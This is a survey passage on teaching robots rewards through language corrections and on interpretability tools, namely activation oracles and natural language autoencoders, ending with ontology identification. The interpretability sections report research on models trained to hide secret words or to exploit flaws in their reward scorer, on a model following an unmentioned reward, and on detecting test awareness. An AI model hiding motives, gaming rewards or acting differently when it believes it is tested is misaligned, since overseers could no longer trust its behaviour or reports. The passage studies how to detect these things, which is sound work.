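People can pick out features much faster with words. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) described a task to GPT-4, such as fetching something to drink water from, and asked which objects and colours mattered. Their system blanked out the rest of the image, and the robot learned the movement from demonstrations showing only what remained. In a study with 18 people, checking GPT-4's selection took much less time than choosing the features by hand. Hwang and colleagues apply a similar mask to reward learning by training the reward to stay the same when irrelevant parts of the robot's input change.

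Instructions often leave preferences unsaid. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, consider a person who throws away a can in two scenes but moves differently in each, for a reason the instruction doesn't give. Their robot asks a language model what preference could explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics. If no answer is clearly the most likely, as when the instruction mentions "my favorite object", the robot asks the person.

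A fourth method, ALGAE, uses a language model to add missing features one at a time. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the robot plans a path with its current reward and compares it with the demonstration. The language model names one feature that would explain the difference and writes code to compute it. IRL then relearns the weights. This repeats until the planned path is close enough to the demonstrated one.

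In a simulated test with the laptop in a new place, ALGAE scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best). A simpler method, in which a language model listed features from the task description without seeing a demonstration, scored 0.54. But when the missing feature was distance from a person, ALGAE scored only 0.53, against 0.50 for the simpler method. The researchers also used the true features to decide when to stop, which a real robot could not do.

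### Three edits to a list of features

ALGAE can only add features, so its list keeps growing. FLEX can also broaden and remove features. Suppose a robot carrying coffee tracks its distance from a bowl, and its owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes up to three edits, each with GPT-4o's help.

The first edit is to add a feature. GPT-4o judges whether the current list covers the correction. Here it doesn't, so GPT-4o proposes distance from the laptop and writes a function to compute it. The researchers supply an example function for distance from a book, which for a laptop would be

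φ_laptop(τ) = Σ_t max(0, 0.4 − d_t).

Here d_t is the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and the laptop at step t. If a path has five steps, at distances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the feature equals 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. The feature is zero for any path that never comes closer than 0.4.

The second edit generalises the features. GPT-4o first states the intent behind the correction, such as protecting electronic devices from liquid. It then checks whether that intent applies to each feature and, if so, rewrites the feature in terms of a property several objects share. In this example, the new function looks up every object marked "electronic" and averages over them, so it also covers the owner's phone.

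This step builds on *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), which describes a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Faced with new objects, a robot that compares appearances might pack a dish scrubber, and one that compares names might pack a toothbrush. If the robot instead infers the intent "pack art supplies", it will pack modelling clay. The right grouping depends on the intent, because clay would not belong if the person were setting aside painting supplies. In four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, grouping by intent worked better than grouping by appearance or by words.

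The third edit is masking, in which GPT-4o decides whether each feature in the list matters for the task. The bowl doesn't, so FLEX removes it. Masking comes last so that GPT-4o judges the features in their final form. The robot then uses IRL to learn from demonstrations how much weight to give the distance from electronics.

### How well the edits work

The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid. In one scenario, a robot crossing a kitchen tracks its distance from the goal and the fridge, and the correction is "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The robot should add the stove as a feature, generalise that feature to all heat sources so that the robot also avoids the kettle, and mask the fridge. Seven scenarios covered every combination of the three edits.

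The experiments compared FLEX with three alternatives: ALGAE; a method that starts with an exhaustive list of features and only masks them; and a single unstructured prompt that asks GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list. The table gives scores for five of the scenarios, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Edits needed | Adding only | Masking only | Unstructured prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
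| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The unstructured prompt used the same language model as FLEX, so breaking the task into steps evidently helped. The unstructured prompt's results were also erratic, and it scored worst in a scenario that needed only one new feature. However, the researchers built each scenario around particular edits, so the table doesn't show how often real corrections need those edits.

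In separate trials of each type of edit, GPT-4o made mistakes in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of masks. If these mistakes were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. The high scores suggest that many of these mistakes do little harm, or that the robot was lucky in the five random layouts used for the table.

A second experiment tested whether the edits still worked as corrections accumulated. A simulated arm carried coffee through five scenes:

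1. Only a bowl is on the table. The user wrongly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl."
2. A laptop appears, and the user tells the robot not to spill on it.
3. The bowl is now so close to the laptop that it draws the arm towards it. The user tells the robot to ignore the bowl.
4. A phone lies next to the laptop. A robot that avoids only laptops keeps clear of both, so the user is satisfied.
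5. Someone has taken the laptop away. A robot that avoids only laptops now carries coffee over the phone, and the user objects.

FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept scoring high. It did equally well in similar sequences with a lit candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones. The competing methods needed more corrections and got worse as they collected irrelevant features. FLEX apparently generalised from the laptop to electronics before it had seen the phone. This generalisation was correct because the researchers had defined the user's preference as avoiding all electronics.

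Twelve people then used FLEX, ALGAE and the masking method, each for a different task. They watched the arm's current motion and a goal motion in a simulator, and typed corrections to bring the current motion closer to the goal. The researchers kept them away from the real arm because some of the rival methods made it move erratically. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both rivals at understanding what they wanted, and higher than ALGAE at completing the task and at leaving other behaviour alone. Differences in ease of use were not significant.

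The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had given on a real robot arm, and FLEX learned the intended rewards by the end of each sequence. Ordinary users can therefore give useful corrections in words. But no participant gave both corrections and demonstrations, so the study did not test whether one person can teach the robot using both.

### When the robot asks

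FLEX relies on the user to notice a problem, which the user in the fourth scene had no reason to do. A robot can also look for gaps itself. Low confidence in every hypothesis, as in the coffee experiments, suggests that a feature is missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026) instead looks for known features that people neglected in their demonstrations. These should vary more between demonstrations than the features people attend to.

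Suppose a woman shows the robot three times how to carry a mug. She tilts the mug by 2, 3 and 4 degrees, and carries it past a laptop at distances of 12, 20 and 28 centimetres. The sample variance is 1 for tilt and 64 for distance. Whether a variance is high depends on the feature, so the robot compares each one with the variances from simulated demonstrators who do or don't attend to that feature. Suppose the typical variance for tilt is 1 with attention and 25 without, and for laptop distance is 10 with attention and 100 without.

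The researchers found that these sample variances roughly follow chi-squared distributions. For three demonstrations, a sample variance of s² then has a probability density of

p(s²) = (1/v) · exp(−s²/v),

where v is the typical variance. For laptop distance, this is 0.0053 without attention and 0.00017 with it, which favours neglect by about 32 to 1. For tilt, the densities are 0.038 and 0.37, which favours attention by almost 10 to 1. If all combinations were equally likely beforehand, the best explanation is that she attended to the tilt and neglected the distance. The robot says that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.

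The robot has to ask because she may simply not care about the laptop. The method's model of behaviour always multiplies the weight on each feature, θ_i, by the person's attention to it, β_i. If either is zero, the feature has no effect on her movements, so the demonstrations look the same either way.

The test can also miss a neglected feature. If the laptop is in a far corner, all her paths may pass it at similar distances without her trying, and the low variance would wrongly suggest that she was taking the laptop into account.

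In simulation, asking about the features with suspicious variances generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random ones. The researchers then had 12 people guide a real robot arm. The robot either gave no guidance, showed the motion it would make, or named the neglected feature, and it always named the correct one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new demonstrations raised the reward by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its motion.

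This gain depended on the robot treating the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the feature it had named. Without this adjustment, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The question may therefore help mainly by giving the robot information about what the person was attending to, rather than by making her demonstration much better. Participants did not find the work easier when the robot named the feature, and only five of the 12 preferred that it do so.

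### Asking people to choose

Demonstrating the motion again may be hard for someone who found it difficult the first time. In their follow-up from October 2026, Merker and colleagues instead show people two motions, A and B, and ask which they prefer. The method keeps what the robot learned about features that the demonstrations covered well, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then models the answer as

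P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β_i θ_i (φ_i(A) − φ_i(B)))).

If motion A stays 2 units further from a person than motion B and the two are otherwise the same, someone whose weight on that distance is θ = 1 would choose A 88% of the time (with β = 1), and someone with θ = −1 would choose it 12% of the time. A choice of A is therefore about 7 times as likely under θ = 1 as under θ = −1. If both motions kept the same distance from the person, the choice would give no information about that weight, so the robot looks for pairs that differ in the neglected feature.

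In simulation, the method's rewards were on average 13.0% better than those of a standard method after five questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%, in one case after four questions. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected starting beliefs and an explanation that named the neglected feature improved the learned reward, and each worked better when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. Participants reported much less physical effort than those who gave demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100), but their overall workload was not significantly lower.

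The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, where the robot had to work out which features were neglected, it sometimes included one that had been taught well. It then discarded good information about that feature and did worse until people's answers had replaced what was lost.

When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as the questions continued. The robot learned about that feature from people's answers, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature, and another preferred to weigh all the features together.

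### A third set of concepts

In these methods, a language model's concepts mediate between the person's and the robot's. FLEX also depends on a list of properties that the researchers wrote for each object. The laptop's properties are "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone is also metal and electronic. "Avoid metal things" would protect both devices as well as "avoid electronics", but it would also stop the robot from carrying coffee past a metal spoon. The robot depends on GPT-4o's common sense to choose the right property.

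GPT-4o also has to choose from the properties on the list, and none of those given for the laptop, the phone or the bowl concerns water damage. If the owner actually wants to protect everything that coffee would ruin, FLEX can't express that with these properties, and her passport may get wet. Designers still have to anticipate every property that a feature might need, even though they no longer have to anticipate every feature. Haug and colleagues' method for reducing the teaching risk had a similar limit, since the teacher could add features only from a fixed list.

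Common sense helps least when preferences are unusual. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that its method fails on personal or counterintuitive preferences, and Peng and colleagues report the same limit for ALGAE. The experiments could not show how serious this limit is, because they tested only sensible preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

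Suppose the owner has a waterproof phone and wants the robot to take the direct route over it. If she says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX will probably protect the phone too. It has no edit for narrowing a feature, so it would have to add the laptop feature again and mask the electronics feature. FLEX generalises between these two edits, which could turn the new laptop feature back into electronics.

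The filter in *Robots That Know What to Ask* has a similar weakness. Before the robot looks at the variances, a language model removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary. If someone has an unusual reason to keep the cup away from an apple but demonstrates this poorly, the robot will never ask about the apple. Without the filter, though, the robot would bother people with questions about every object they had ignored.

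A feature may also be hard to name or code. FLEX deals with rigid objects and fairly slow movements, and its researchers expect that fast movements or soft objects may need more than words. Someone who can't describe how she wants a cloth folded may still be able to guide the robot's arm through examples, so the older method remains useful.

Even a simply named feature can mean different things to different people. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants showed it how close it could safely go, while others kept as far away as possible. The standard deviation of this feature was 0.137 with guidance, compared with 0.062 without it. Both groups understood distance from the laptop, but they interpreted the robot's message differently.

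When people teach a robot, they don't separate features from weights as neatly as FLEX does. "Stay even further away from the laptop" names a feature but is mainly about how much weight that feature should get. FLEX assumes that corrections carry information only about features, so it would ignore the request for more distance and learn the weight only from the demonstrations.

An advantage of named features is that the robot's owner can read them. The interface in the FLEX study showed participants only the scene and the robot's motion. In the fourth scene, a robot that avoided only laptops would have appeared to move correctly, but a list that included "laptop" and not phones would have revealed the gap while the laptop was still there.

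## Putting a model's activations into words

FLEX's features are readable because GPT-4o names them. A language model's activations have no names, and most tools for reading them rely on people to supply the concepts. A probe finds only the concept its designer chose, and a sparse autoencoder finds features that somebody still has to interpret. Researchers have therefore begun training language models to translate activations into English.

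### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive in tone, and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, an early layer of the oracle computes a vector h, to which the researchers add an activation v from the other model, rescaled to the length of h:

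h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle then answers as if v were part of what it had read. It learned to do this from about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions given to a chatbot, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as about its tone or truth. The rest were requests for the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Examples of this last kind need no labels and can be made from any text.

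The hardest tests concerned information in a model's weights that never appeared in its input. One set of models had learned to give clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. Other models had learned biographies of 100 fictional people. The oracles were given activations from a sentence that gave only a person's name, then asked questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" Those for open models answered about 14% correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

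Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly without indicating doubt. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian may answer yes because that sounds plausible. Researchers already knew the answers to the training questions about instructions and texts, so an oracle may learn to report what people would believe instead of what the model represents.

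### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model at Anthropic. The verbaliser V takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the average squared error,

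L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², with z drawn from V(h).

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because its output is a series of separate word choices, which rules out regression. In the openly released versions, it writes several descriptions of each activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

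L does not require z to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Two additions keep them readable. The first is a warm start. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Initial training of both copies on these summaries brought the variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4.

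The other addition is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) explains that this penalty pulls the verbaliser back towards its warm-started version. If gibberish would help the reconstructor slightly, but the warm-started verbaliser would almost never have written it, the penalty outweighs the gain.

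Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions nevertheless relied on a code private to the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French barely reduced the variance explained, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the verbaliser gets its style and much of its vocabulary from the warm start, so its descriptions begin from one model's prediction of what another model would treat as important. As with FLEX, this adds a third set of concepts between the person's and the machine's.

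### The user who seemed to be Russian

Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the model answered in Russian when given a prompt that mentioned vodka but was entirely in English. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations into words token by token, the descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after they changed the word to "champagne".

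They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often each language appeared in the descriptions. The language the model switched to appeared long before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly appeared at all. According to the descriptions, the model had concluded from slight, misleading cues that the user's first language was "really" something other than English.

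This suggested that the cause might be some of the fine-tuning examples. Someone might have translated a Russian question into English, say, but forgotten to translate its Russian answer. The researchers looked for examples like this in the training data and found them.

These examples are demonstrations that teach the wrong lesson. Whoever wrote the original pairs answered in the language of the question. Translating the question removed the reason to answer in Russian. A model will give the Russian answer a very low probability if it relies on the language of the prompt, but can give it a higher one if it detects traces of a Russian original, such as a name or an odd turn of phrase. Training therefore strengthens whatever detects those traces. The rule that best fits the faulty pairs is to answer in the user's native language, and the model applied it to people who had chosen to write in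 English.

An engineer might have suspected bad data from the Russian answers alone. The descriptions also indicated that the model represented the user as foreign from early in the conversation, which pointed to prompts with a hidden foreign origin rather than, say, stray Russian documents. Finding such prompts in the training data supports this explanation, but the decisive test would be to retrain the model without them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark for the same kind of knowledge, which tests whether descriptions reveal which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay speaks. A model may use this information to predict text but has probably not learned to mention it.

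### Editing a description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

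h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original).

When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

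The weakness of the rhyme test is that the edit contains the word it is meant to produce. A second test avoided this. The system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector of the same kind had less effect.

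Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief about what earns the reward. However, the model always gave odd numbers when there was no formula, as requested. It would therefore also have returned to odd numbers if the edit had only erased the reward from its activations instead of turning it into a penalty. The set-up is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

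### The objection that identifying is not explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction doesn't show that a description is a good explanation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An NLA scores a description by how accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs text that identifies it, by picking it out from other activations.
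3. Text can identify an activation and still be wrong, or silent, about what it does in the model.
4. A high score is therefore no evidence that a description is right about what the activation does.

They imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is trying to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the part about apologetic words alone. If so, deleting the part about bad news would not lower the score. Replacing that part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt vector. Distinguishing the true account from the false one would require an experiment on the model.

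A test by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, supports the claim that identifying an activation is easier than describing it. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Ten yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one item in 1,000, and they need not be the important ones.

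The argument shows that a description can allow good reconstruction without being informative, but not how often this happens. When an activation encodes a plan, as at the end of the carrot line, naming the plan may be the shortest way to identify the activation. On five tests with known answers, descriptions also became more informative as reconstruction improved, although some gains were small (from 83% to 86% on a classification test).

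There is also good evidence that the verbaliser can name what a vector represents, even when the vector is unlike those in its training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic on activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had an NLA describe the result. Across four models, the descriptions at the best position contained the expected word (in this example, "queen") 80% to 87% of the time, and almost never contained the subtracted word. The results give little evidence of what the model uses the vector for, which is what Šekrst and Geld doubt.

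### What experiments and other methods can confirm

One could reply that the editing tests were experiments on the model, and that since changing a word in the description changed the rhyme, the word did more than label the activation. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but point out that the new word led the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and that the researchers learned what that region does by steering the model and watching its output. The experiment therefore supports this description but gives no general reason to trust others with equally good scores. Šekrst and Geld propose making such edits routine. Researchers would change the part of a description that states a purpose and see whether the reconstruction moves. If it does, they would steer the model with the difference and check its behaviour.

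Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also support their main cases with other methods. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, confirmed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 before using the tool and gave that answer more weight than the tool's result.

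In another test, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports that auditors with an NLA found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data that instilled it, compared with less than 3% for auditors without an NLA. The success rate is low, but the researchers knew the right answer and could check the auditors' findings against it.

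Šekrst and Geld reply that such confirmation is missing where people most want it, because nobody planted the motives of an ordinary model. Their main example is a model's awareness that it is being tested. On a popular coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested this awareness in 26% of problems, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from this awareness, or rewrote the tests to look more realistic.

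These checks show that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use. It could be the belief "this is a test", or a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formats, since all of these would change together. The measure flagged two of 50 real coding sessions inside Anthropic, and in both the user was designing a test, which suggests that it detects more than the belief. "I am being tested" and "this looks like test material" fit most of the evidence equally well, just as "avoid the laptop" and "avoid the corner" fitted the same robot paths. Separating them would require realistic tests and artificial-looking real requests.

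The announcement describes the method as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, and Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will take the output as testimony. The researchers advise more caution. They use NLAs to generate hypotheses, which they try to confirm by other means before fully trusting them.

### Invented details and missing concepts

Some errors are easy to catch by comparing the description with the text that produced the activation. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA correctly identified the subject but also named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were generally more reliable about themes than about names and quotations, and that false details were usually related to the real subject. A detail was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring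 tokens.

The rate of false details stayed roughly constant during training. The researchers also deleted single statements from descriptions to measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true statement did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related statement did more than deleting an unrelated one, though both patterns were noisy. Šekrst and Geld see this as support for their view. If the score rewarded truth, false details should become rarer with training. It seems to reward closeness to the right subject, so even a false mention of a chronicle from the right dynasty could score well.

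All of these statements were about the text. It is unknown whether descriptions of the model's own processing are more or less accurate, so Šekrst and Geld recommend treating the measured error rate as a minimum. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges descriptions one statement at a time, and compares the score from the reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser with the score from an independent reconstructor.

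Omissions from an NLA's descriptions are harder to notice than invented details. The NLA that helped auditors find the model's hidden motive was trained on a layer just before the middle of the network. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer included some of the model's odd habits but never the motive behind them.

Activation oracles can learn to overlook a concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. They then trained oracles on the activations of different copies. Surprisingly, the oracle trained on the copy that hides "leaf" was the worst at finding "leaf".

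| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the hidden word exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. Undoing the fine-tuning in these oracles' middle layers restored much of their ability to name the word, so the information had reached them but was lost before they produced an answer. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

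A likely explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in all of the oracle's training activations, whatever the question was. A constant trace can't help predict the right answer, so the oracle would have learned to ignore it. The experiment used one small model and five artificial secrets, but it suggests that an oracle trained on the model under suspicion may miss the concept most worth reporting because that concept is always present.

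### New words for machine concepts

Oracles and NLAs both answer in existing English, which may have no word for what a model represents. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should coin new words for such concepts. A new word leaves open how closely the model's concept matches a human one. If researchers instead find a part of a network that responds to positive reviews and call it "sentiment", they may assume the word's usual meaning and stop looking for ways the model's concept differs from it.

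Their method adds a new word w to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word by a vector, called its embedding, and training adjusts only the embedding e_w of the new word:

min over e_w of E[ℓ(x, y⁺, y⁻)].

Here x is a prompt that contains the new word, y⁺ is an answer that fits the concept, y⁻ is one that doesn't, and ℓ is a loss that falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

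New words can be used to teach a model human concepts and to help people understand the model's own. Google's Gemma, asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, nearly always chose 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen number even after 100 guesses. A word trained to mean "different from your earlier answers" made its guesses far more varied. Hewitt and colleagues trained another word on answers that Gemma had rated highly, so that it meant "good" by Gemma's standards. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, the model wrote an effusive one, but when asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused to give a recipe. The average ratings for the two kinds of request differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

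Hewitt and colleagues defend coining new words against the objection that existing words are enough, since a long enough description can express any concept. They argue that a language without the word "house" would be clumsy, and that its speakers could not go on to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They concede that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. This is close to Šekrst and Geld's distinction, except that a new word isn't presented as an explanation.

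One can ask the model what such a word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had Gemma describe its new words or list synonyms for them. They then replaced each new word with its description or a synonym and checked whether the model behaved the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples each replacement closed.

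| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

This check is stricter than reconstruction because it tests behaviour, but a description can pass it and still mislead a human reader. The description for wrong answers recommended random words, strings of characters and spelling mistakes. It made the model's answers even more wrong than the new word did, presumably because gibberish also counts as wrong. But a person reading it would not guess that the training examples were ordinary incorrect answers.

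Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The two models therefore shared a meaning of "lack" that no English speaker would recognise. Neither this check nor the NLA's reconstruction score measures whether a person who reads the description can predict what the model will do.

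New words may be most useful for concepts that are hard to define otherwise. The same researchers trained a new word to mean "an answer that Gemini would find more probable than the usual one". Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained examples instead.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) applies the idea to unwanted traits that a model might pick up during fine-tuning. The method trains a new word to stand for the trait, uses that word as the entire system prompt during fine-tuning on the risky examples, and removes it before release. The aim is similar to the effect of the computer security class on GPT-4o. If the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training is less likely to make it part of the model's default character. People don't need to understand the word for this purpose, as long as it has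 the right meaning to the model.

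## Training a model to report what it knows

A description of a model's activations covers only the model's current concepts, which further learning may change. This is a particular problem when the model's goal is defined in terms of those concepts. The ontology identification problem is how to give an agent a goal that keeps its meaning when the agent's picture of the world changes.

Diamond is a good test case because its definition looks exact: carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build a program to make as much diamond as possible. Its model of the world is a list of atoms, each with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The program measures diamond by counting the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. Its experiments then show that atoms have parts.

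If the program can only represent worlds made of indivisible atoms, its best explanation of the new results may be a gigantic computer, built from such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and produces the program's sensor readings. The program would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer. If it can represent nuclei, its new model may contain no 6s, so its count of them would be zero whatever it does. It would then choose its actions based only on the tiny probability that atoms are indivisible after all.

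The programmers would want the program to redefine carbon as any atom with six protons in its nucleus. But carbon nuclei can have six, seven or eight neutrons, and the original goal doesn't specify whether all of them count as carbon. This hardly matters for diamonds, but a goal about people would raise the same question about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities we value in a person.

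### Translating a goal into a new ontology

The diamond program faces what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. De Blanc's proposal is to keep the old goal and translate each new state back into the old ontology. Let U₀ score the old states, and let φ(o | s) be the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o. The new goal is then

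U₁(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) · U₀(o).

To find φ, the method searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either ontology be used in place of the other. Translating a state from the new ontology into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as using the new ontology directly. Both ontologies should also predict the same sensor readings.

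In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map de Blanc's program found matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second new cell with the second old one, and the fourth new cell with the third old one. It split the middle new cell about evenly between the second and third old cells. The rightmost new cell gets a score of 1 and the others get 0, as the programmers would hope.

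The result is less reassuring if the programmers wanted the agent in the third of the four cells. That cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, but in the new corridor these are different cells. With the same φ, the first scores 1 and the second about 0.5. The agent would go to the first even if the programmers had meant the second, because a list of scores for four cells can't record which they meant.

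The method also requires both ontologies to be written out in full as tables of states and transitions, and de Blanc acknowledges that the method is impractical for large ontologies. Nobody can write out a neural network's ontology this way. An alternative is to leave the network's concepts unchanged and train it to answer questions posed in human concepts.

### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores this alternative through a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A predictor takes video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

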